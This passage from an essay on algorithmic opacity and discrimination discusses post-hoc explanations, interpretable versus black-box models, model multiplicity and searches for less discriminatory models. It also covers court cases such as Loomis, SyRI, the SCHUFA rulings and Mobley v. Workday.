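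### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues think critics have become too pessimistic about post-hoc explanations. They grant that these explanations are only approximations, but argue that the same is true of many useful scientific models and often of experts' accounts of their own decisions. An explanation can be useful if it helps someone predict how the output would change with the inputs, and in one influential experiment explanations improved people's ability to do this.

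Their strongest evidence comes from a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it most. The highlighting made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, an effect the highlighted biographies did not have.

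The difference may depend on whether the reader can check the explanation. A radiologist can see whether a highlighted patch contains a lesion, but a loan officer who learns that postcode lowered a score has no similar way to check whether the applicant will repay. If this is right, the defence is more convincing for medical images than for credit, hiring or parole, where most complaints of discrimination arise. Even in medicine, a radiologist cannot tell from a highlighted lung whether the system misses more disease in Black patients.

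Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce blind trust, such as combining several explanations or requiring doctors to form their own view before seeing the system's. The apartment experiments give some support to the second idea.

Doubtful explanations are less of a problem for developers, because they can test them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical model that seems accurate because patients' ID numbers happen to correlate with their diagnoses in the data. This would be hard to detect from the predictions alone, but an explanation that lists the ID number would reveal it. The developer can then remove the number and retrain the model. In the experiments that introduced LIME, people without expertise used it to choose the better of two text-sorting models and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words. The same approach could uncover a known proxy, such as attendance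 at a women's college. But an explanation that shows no problem does not prove that the model is sound, since other researchers have found that these methods can fail to reveal misleading correlations.

A borrower cannot retrain the lender's model. To contest a refusal, she mainly needs to know which facts the lender used, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual can tell her what would have changed it, and she can check this if the lender promises to honour it. Without that promise, she may pay her bills on time for a year, only for the counterfactual to no longer hold because the lender has retrained its model.

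### Explaining the system instead of the decision

None of this helps much in finding a pattern across groups. Loi and colleagues therefore propose "design publicity", which means publishing what people need to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. The system's owner would explain its goal, how the developers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, how well the system achieves it, and whether the owner applies the same rules to everyone.

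They illustrate this with a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep terrorists out. Its owner would state that the aim is to prevent an attack without disrupting matches or treating any group unfairly. The vendor would disclose that it had counted admitting a terrorist as being as bad as turning away an innocent fan, and that it had defined fairness as equal error rates across racial and gender groups. It would also publish those error rates, describe its test data, and say where the system works badly, for example in poor light. Security experts could object that missing a terrorist is far worse, and campaigners could object to how the police compiled the list of suspects, without either group needing to understand the network.

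The hospital software that used patients' costs as a measure of their need shows why the second item matters. One published sentence about that choice would have let doctors object to it. Shapley values for each patient would have explained the predicted cost, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Design publicity still depends on honest and sufficiently detailed figures from the owner. The hiring company pymetrics, for example, had accurate pooled results that concealed disparities in particular jobs. Páez describes a related proposal by Langenkamp and colleagues for "algorithmic transparency reports", which would cover a model's purpose, data, performance and intended use. The reports would remain confidential and serve as evidence if someone complained. Confidentiality might make companies more candid, but it would also prevent the public argument that Loi and colleagues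 want, and a person who does not suspect discrimination would have no reason to complain.

Loi and colleagues argue that if a system's design is justified and its owner applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including the mistaken ones. They reason that predictions can never be perfect, and that making an exception for one person would be unfair to everyone else who wanted one. Their example is a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but makes an exception for the head physician's son.

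That argument is persuasive for errors that nobody could have avoided, but less so for an applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payments, or whose missing address history counts as zero years. Published error rates would include her refusal among many mistakes, but she wouldn't learn from them that hers was easy to correct. She might learn that from an explanation of her refusal if it listed the facts the lender had used.

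## Comparisons of interpretable and opaque models

A model that people can read does not need a post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions about bail, credit, medical treatment and similar matters.

Rudin argues that explanations must be wrong somewhere, and that an explanation can reproduce a model's answers while using different inputs. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so a program could attribute a reoffending score to race even if the score was calculated without it. An explanation can also leave out too much. For example, programs that highlight the parts of a photograph a network used can highlight nearly the same parts as evidence for a husky and for a flute.

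An opaque model's predictions are hard to combine with information the model does not use. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of files will contain at least one mistake.

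Rudin rejects the common justification that opaque models are more accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. Analysts who can interpret a model may also notice and correct errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

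### Checking a model with three rules

CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, searches for a short list of if-then rules that makes this total as small as possible:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. From records in Broward County, where ProPublica tested COMPAS, the algorithm produced this model:

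- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see that this model treats young men worse than young women, and Rudin notes that including sex as a variable is optional. Race is not a variable in the model, so a reader has to look for proxies for it. Prior offences are an obvious candidate because they depend partly on policing.

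An investigator can then count how many defendants each rule flags. Suppose the list flags 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 25 of every 100 white ones, and the rule about more than three prior offences accounts for 28 of the 40 and 14 of the 25. That rule produces 14 of the 15 percentage points of the gap. With a spreadsheet and the defendants' records, the investigator could test how deleting the rule, or counting only recent offences, changes the gap and the list's accuracy.

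Rudin reports that the three rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence that courts did not need a secret tool with 130 inputs. But it doesn't show that short rules can match a neural network, because COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be readable if it were not secret.

### Accuracy on tables of data

A 2018 credit-scoring competition tested Rudin's claim more directly. The American company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and a team that included her won a prize with one.

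Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024) ran a much broader comparison, on 110 datasets, in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box*. Their readable method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, produces a weighted sum like the imaginary bank's formula, but the sum can also include squares of inputs and products of two inputs. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes their terms from the formula. It is heavier for squares and products, so they stay in the formula only if the evidence for them is strong.

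Its rivals included random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees that correct one another, as Rotterdam's welfare model did.

| Method | Average AUC, yes-or-no outcomes | Within 5% of the best method, yes-or-no outcomes | Within 5% of the best method, numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-ranked lasso | 0.86 | 79% of datasets | 62% of datasets |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 71% | 46% |
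| Random forests | 0.85 | 70% | 59% |
| Neural networks | 0.83 | 56% | 36% |
| Support vector machines | 0.73 | 18% | 36% |

The readable method performed about as well on average as XGBoost and random forests, with no statistically significant differences. On one dataset, where the answer depended on whether the sum of five yes-or-no inputs was even, it did no better than guessing, while the neural network scored 0.99. Few decisions about people are likely to follow such a rule.

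Peterson and colleagues tested their own method on datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows and mostly left the competing methods at their default settings. They expect newer algorithms to do better, which matters most for neural networks. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which on average beat boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that performs as well as XGBoost at its default settings might therefore perform worse than such a network.

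*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. Singh and Castillo trained CatBoost and a points table with whole-number weights, then tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

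| | Points table | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 43.0% | 46.6% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates between groups | 2.5 points | 11.4 points |

The points table was nearly as accurate as CatBoost and treated groups defined by age, sex and nationality more equally. However, on the training data the gap between groups was larger for the points table (30 points) than for CatBoost (18), so its advantage in fairness might not last. The evidence for similar accuracy is more convincing because it comes from people released after those in the training data, and a prison would also apply the model to later releases.

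### Images, speech and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved accuracy on images. Unlike a column of missed payments, a single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a model has to form concepts from thousands of them.

Rudin and colleagues tried to make image networks easier to interpret. One of their networks identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, and nobody can read that measure as they could a short list of rules.

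No interpretable model performs nearly as well as today's large networks on open-ended work with speech or text. But using such data can be a choice. An employer that ranks CVs with a language model, for example, could often collect the same facts through a form, as tabular data that an interpretable model can use.

### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate but differ in other ways, including whom they reject. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. The bank has two models, one of which relies heavily on length of residence and the other on whether people have paid their rent on time.

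| | Residence model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 70 (55 repay, 15 default) | 53 (45 repay, 8 default) |
| Approved in group B | 30 (25 repay, 5 default) | 47 (35 repay, 12 default) |
| Approved in total | 100 (80 repay, 20 default) | 100 (80 repay, 20 default) |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Group B's approval rate ÷ group A's | 0.43 | 0.89 |

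If all the loans are the same size, the bank has no business reason to prefer the residence model. The choice still matters to applicants, because with the rent model the bank approves ten more people from group B who would repay, and ten fewer from group A.

Models can also make identical predictions from different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made the same prediction in every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Counting approvals would not reveal this difference, but someone who could read both models would see it.

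How many people predictive multiplicity affects depends partly on how one counts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a dataset with more than two million near-optimal decision trees, where about 52% of cases could get a different answer from at least one competing tree. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based models with similar accuracy and fairness. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, while nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78.

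For each remaining prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model estimates the lowest risk. This cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% with the single points table to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much extra risk to the public is acceptable.

Rudin uses multiplicity, the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy, to explain why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields. If the set of such models is large and varied, at least one of them is probably simple. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results so far. Reoffending and repayment depend partly on events that no record contains, such as a lost job, so many models can predict them about equally well. The dataset with the even sums follows an exact rule, so very few models can match the accuracy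 of the best one.

### A duty to search for a less discriminatory model

In an American disparate-impact case, even if a firm justifies a disparity by a business need, the claimant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that would meet the need equally well with a smaller disparity. The rent model would be such an alternative to the residence model.

A rejected applicant rarely has the data to build a less discriminatory alternative model. Emily Black and colleagues therefore propose requiring firms to make a reasonable search for one. To do this, a firm has to know which groups its applicants belong to. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang reports that many firms avoid collecting or using this information, partly because they fear it will expose them to discrimination claims.

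Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far such a duty could go. A firm might argue that accuracy requires some disparity. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR. In the bank's case, TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and λ is how much approving bad borrowers matters. A model with equal approval rates and no loss of usefulness can exist as long as U is no higher than

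U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good borrowers in each group. With λ = 1, the bank's threshold is 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8. Both of its models have a U of only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In principle, it could approve 50 people from each group (45 who repay and 5 who default in group A, 35 and 15 in group B) and do equally well.

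A set of decisions may exist even if no one can build a model to make them, because the calculation uses knowledge of who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, although a firm with full information could efficiently find a close approximation. Claimants face a limit too, because a flexible enough model can be fitted to the people in past data so that it looks accurate and fair on those data. A court would therefore have to ask whether a claimant's alternative would probably work for new applicants.

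Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest 100 times on income data and picked the version with the smallest disparity. This reduced the disparity on new data by about one percentage point and made the model slightly more useful. The same search made no significant difference on a small German credit dataset. Even on the income data, the chosen version was the least discriminatory on new data only 37% of the time, so it would be harsh to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later turned out to be fairer.

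*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses when a firm may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Its method calculates an upper limit on how much another round of training is likely to reduce the disparity, and the firm stops once a reduction of that size would be worth less than the round costs. On public data about credit and housing, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point.

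Training cost a tiny fraction of a cent per model, but the datasets were small. Hays and colleagues expect training on larger ones to cost more and perhaps bring less benefit. Their certificate also covers only repeats of the same training procedure. If a hospital's model predicts patients' costs, for example, repeating its training will not produce a model that predicts illness.

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) show another reason why retraining may not be enough. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model picks four qualified people and one unqualified one. Sixty different selections would do equally well, but two models can produce at most two of them. If the training data lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky, searching among those models may never turn up one that gives these people a place.

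In the United States, the duty also depends on whether anyone enforces disparate-impact law. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). That October, two organisations sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cuts to its equal-credit rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

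### When opacity has no benefit

An organisation that uses an opaque model when a readable one would do the job equally well has chosen its objective opacity. Rudin proposes banning black boxes in such cases for certain high-stakes decisions. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, but it would need outside checks. Readable models can take more skill and computing time to build than opaque ones, and a vendor selling a secret product has little reason to build a readable one well, since a bad points table would make its black box look necessary.

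Models can also become harder to read as they grow. Rudin suggests that people can handle only about seven items at once, but the Catalan models could draw on 43 inputs. Even a small decision tree can mislead. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read an explanation off an interpretable model may include inputs that made no difference. Suppose a lender's tree first asks whether an applicant rents or owns a home, then refuses anyone with three missed payments on either branch. A tenant who follows her path through the tree may think that renting counted against her. A computer can quickly find and remove such redundant conditions, so this is a reason to add explanations to readable models rather than use opaque ones.

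A more serious objection to readable models is that they can discriminate too, as the Dutch fraud scorecard did. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, marketing professor Walter Zhang says that a simple rule can discriminate more than a complex model because the complex model can make finer distinctions. For example, a rule that refuses all newcomers harms immigrants with excellent payment records, whom a more detailed model might approve.

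Where an opaque model really is more accurate, replacing it with an interpretable one leads to more wrong decisions. If a lender with 100,000 applicants switches to an interpretable model that is two percentage points less accurate, it makes 2,000 more mistakes, including some refusals of people who would have repaid. Zhang adds that accurate black boxes can benefit customers when firms compete for them with better offers. A firm with little competition might use the same accuracy to work out how much more it can charge each person.

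## Court cases: challenging a decision that is secret or unexplained

Someone harmed by an opaque system can sue its owner. A judge can order the owner to hand over records, appoint an expert to study them, and rule against an owner who refuses to explain. Journalists and researchers have none of these powers. But a judge decides only the claims that people bring, and people who suspect that a hidden system is biased can rarely prove it when they sue. Many of the best-known cases are therefore about fair procedure.

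### Secrecy and fair procedure

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after reading a report that included high COMPAS risk scores. Loomis could see the scores but not how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, he argued that using the scores at sentencing violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check their accuracy. He also objected to the program's use of gender.

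The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claims in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It accepted the use of gender because this made the scores more accurate. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required a written warning with every report. The warning mentions that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores overstate the risk for minority offenders.

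The court's point about checking the inputs is weak. A borrower who confirms that she missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years still can't tell whether the bank weighed these facts sensibly. If COMPAS is the logistic regression that Northpointe described, its opacity was chosen, and showing the formula to a defence expert bound to confidentiality would have removed most of it. The warning is a poor substitute for disclosure, because a judge who reads it learns that a score may be biased but not by how much.

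Loomis could not simply have claimed indirect discrimination (disparate impact) instead. As Selmi explains in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, a discrimination claim under the US Constitution requires proof of intent, and disparate-impact claims rest on statutes covering areas such as employment and housing.

Teachers in Houston did better with a due process claim. Their school district dismissed some teachers partly on the basis of scores from EVAAS, a program that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. Its maker, SAS, kept the code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge rejected several of their claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. The judge added that SAS could keep the code secret, but the district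 might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The case settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as they could not be verified. The judge had only refused to decide the claim in the district's favour before trial, although Selmi cites the ruling as a finding that the district had violated due process.

Most of this opacity was chosen, but disclosure would not have removed all of it. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's data, so correcting one mistake required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

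In *Ewert v. Canada*, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the Canadian prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but nobody had done the research to find out. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Ewert's constitutional claim of discrimination failed because he had no evidence that the tools overstated the risk for Indigenous people. The lack of research had helped him prove neglect, but it also kept him from proving bias. This opacity was also chosen, since the service could have commissioned the research.

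The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies, to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour, and did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Civil rights groups sued, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination against poorer people and those with an immigrant background. Without seeing the model, the court could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. It also could not establish whether SyRI used self-learning methods, so the secrecy hid whether any of the system's opacity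 was intrinsic.

When a court cannot examine a system, it has to decide which side loses because of that. The courts in Wisconsin and The Hague both lacked the information to rule out bias, but this counted against Loomis in Wisconsin and against the government in The Hague. The cases were also decided under different laws, and Loomis was challenging his own sentence, while the Dutch groups were challenging a whole programme.

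### A right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person generally has safeguards such as the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

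Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people could therefore demand only a general description of a system, not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

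In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when a bank relies on someone else's score. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the inputs and weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. She could not expect an explanation from the lender either, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

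The court closed this gap by holding that the score itself is a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied, and SCHUFA itself had to provide the information about the logic of its scoring.

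*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information.

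The CJEU held that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result in her case. The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand the decision from either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

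The imaginary bank would therefore have to mention length of residence as well as the missed payments. But to show that its formula disadvantages recent immigrants, an applicant would still need the refusal rates for each group, and Article 15 covers only her own case.

The court added that complexity does not excuse a company from giving an explanation, but it did not say how a lender that uses a neural network should comply. A post-hoc explanation may not be enough, since the court requires an account of what the lender "actually applied".

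Trade secrets do not automatically override the right either. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The procedure also lets the regulator or court check whether the company's explanation is true, which matters when the company's first explanation contradicts the score it gave.

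### What German courts have made of it

The SCHUFA case then returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the woman complained. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the ruling. The woman had applied for a 5,000-euro loan. Using a special model for this lender's loans, SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although she had no missed payments on file.

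The court held that SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used, rank them by influence, and explain why they predict repayment and how changes would alter the score. It must also say whether her neighbourhood affected the score, which could reveal a proxy for ethnic origin. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. But the judges saw no good reason to withhold the explanation, especially since SCHUFA had already announced a new score that people could calculate themselves. The court let the data protection authority decide how to enforce the ruling, and allowed an appeal.

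Other German courts disagree about when a score counts as a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that some lower courts have presumed that lenders rely heavily on SCHUFA's scores. The regional court in Bayreuth, for example, awarded a claimant 3,000 euros. In that ruling (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025), the court held that SCHUFA must explain which inputs affect the score and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no defence. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required specific proof that the score determined the decision in question.

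Under the stricter approach, a claimant who wants an explanation of the score must first prove how the lender used it, but the lender holds that evidence. Lenders can also weaken the claim in advance by documenting an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role, as PayTechLaw advises those who want to stay outside Article 22 to do. That assessment may be genuine, or the person making it may almost always follow the score.

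Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question on 18 June 2026, in an appeal against a Dresden ruling that had granted broad rights to information. According to Ad Hoc News (2026), the judges indicated that they would probably overturn that ruling because calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision. They scheduled their decision for 21 October 2026. If they overturn the ruling on those grounds, claimants' cases would depend more on what they can prove about the lender.

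### Proving discrimination by a hidden model

A claim of indirect discrimination needs evidence about groups. In the United States, it has three steps:

- The claimant shows that a particular practice has caused a statistically significant disparity.
- The employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
- If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

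At the first step, the claimant can treat the model as a sealed box. Suppose an employer's software passes 45% of applicants under 40 and 30% of older ones. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many people applied. If the software treated both groups alike, the gap would typically vary by about one standard error:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p is the overall pass rate, 37.5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups.

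| | 20 applicants in each group | 200 applicants in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 who pass | 9 (45%) | 90 (45%) |
| 40 or older who pass | 6 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Standard error | 15.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.0 | 3.1 |

American courts often look for a gap of at least two standard errors. The claimant therefore needs the results of hundreds of applicants, and she usually has only her own. She can ask the court to order the employer to disclose the rest, but first her complaint has to be plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

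A claimant does not have to find the part of the model that causes the gap. She must normally identify a particular practice, but Selmi points out that the American employment statute lets her treat a whole process as one practice if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". An intrinsically opaque model fits that description well.

Under European law, an employer's secrecy can count against it in a discrimination case. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's court considered a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court decided that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whom the employer hired or why, but that a national court may treat a complete refusal to disclose this information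 as one sign of discrimination. Neither case involved an algorithm, but the reasoning applies easily to a secret hiring model.

### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applicants, discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied. He could not see how the software had assessed him or how other applicants had fared, so he relied largely on the number and speed of the rejections. This secrecy is chosen. The rulings so far do not establish whether the models are also intrinsically opaque.

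In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let him bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants across the country. Selmi notes that employers can justify a disparity more easily under the age discrimination statute than under the one that covers race and sex, so the age claim may be harder to win.

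In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit now includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to imply that the California company was subject to the laws of all 50 states instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

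In August 2025 another applicant, Arshon Harper, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its screening software relied on proxies for race. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company, under laws on consumer reports. They argue that applicants have a right to see and correct the company's assessments of them, a claim that does not require proof of discrimination.

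### Does opacity defeat the claim?

Many scholars expect opaque models to escape disparate-impact law at the second step. A model trained to predict good performance will normally correlate with performance, so an employer could call it job-related without knowing why it works. Barocas and Selbst saw good reason to believe that many such models would pass this step.

Selmi calls this the "trust us" defence and thinks it should fail, because the employer has the burden of proof. Courts have examined employers' tests closely even when the scores correlated with performance. In one case, Philadelphia's transit authority required police applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, which excluded many women. The authority argued that faster officers were always better, but the court required it to show that the standard reflected the minimum needed for the job. A model's success with the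 people an employer hired also does not show that the rejected applicants would have done worse.

Selmi also argues that the third step would become useless if an employer could win without explaining its model, because the claimant would have nothing to compare an alternative with. Either claimants or employers would then win nearly every case about an inscrutable model, and Selmi thinks it should be the claimants.

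This was a prediction, since Selmi knew of no case about an inscrutable algorithm when the essay appeared in 2021. Selmi may also underestimate what an employer can prove by testing. An employer could hire some applicants whom its model would have rejected and compare their performance with that of the other hires. If they did much worse, a court might reasonably accept the model as job-related without an explanation of how it works.

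A claimant can still lose when the rule is readable. An employer that rejects everyone from one postcode can explain why, and Selmi accepts that commuting distance might be a valid criterion where staff turnover is a serious concern. An employer whose model uses 400 trivial facts would have more trouble justifying the same disparity.

Kim and Eisler (2026) go further in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, arguing that disparate-impact law is better suited to algorithms than to people. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they stress that investigators can test an algorithm in ways they cannot test a manager. They add that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes its results easier to analyse, and that it is a single process, whereas moods, habits and workplace culture all influence a human decision.

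Using the same system across many decisions helps plaintiffs meet the requirement to identify a practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. The judge in the Workday case, by contrast, described the company's recommendation system as a "unified policy".

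Kim and Eisler think a lack of information explains why few claims have succeeded. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result. Kim and Eisler therefore conclude that the black box is the wrong thing to worry about. Their argument is convincing for intrinsic opacity, because results can still be counted. But the information is missing largely because of chosen opacity. If an employer does not disclose that it uses a model, or how each group fares, even a simple model is a black box to applicants.

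They also overstate how reproducible algorithms are. Language models can treat a group differently when an employer adds a paragraph about company culture, and vendors often replace their models. A claimant who sues two years later can repeat the test only if someone has kept the model, the settings and the applications. Kim and Eisler treat disputes over trade secrets as a secondary problem, but an expert needs access to all this material to test an alternative at the third step. Selmi thinks the claimant must also understand how the model decides, although retraining it without a suspicious input may be enough.

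### The disputes that get that far

Court cases can force the disclosure of reasons and records, but they are a poor sample of the harm algorithms cause. Kim and Eisler point out that only injuries visible enough for someone to sue over reach the legal system. Many of these suits settle before a court rules on bias. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054 to settle the US Justice Department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which concerned how Meta delivered housing advertisements. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000.

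Government agencies brought both of these cases, and they may now bring fewer. According to Kim and Eisler, the Trump administration indicated in a June 2026 legal memo that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. Private claimants can still sue, and a later administration can reverse the policy. A claimant who wins may also face a new obstacle in getting a remedy, because redesigning a model with race in mind could itself be challenged as intentional discrimination.

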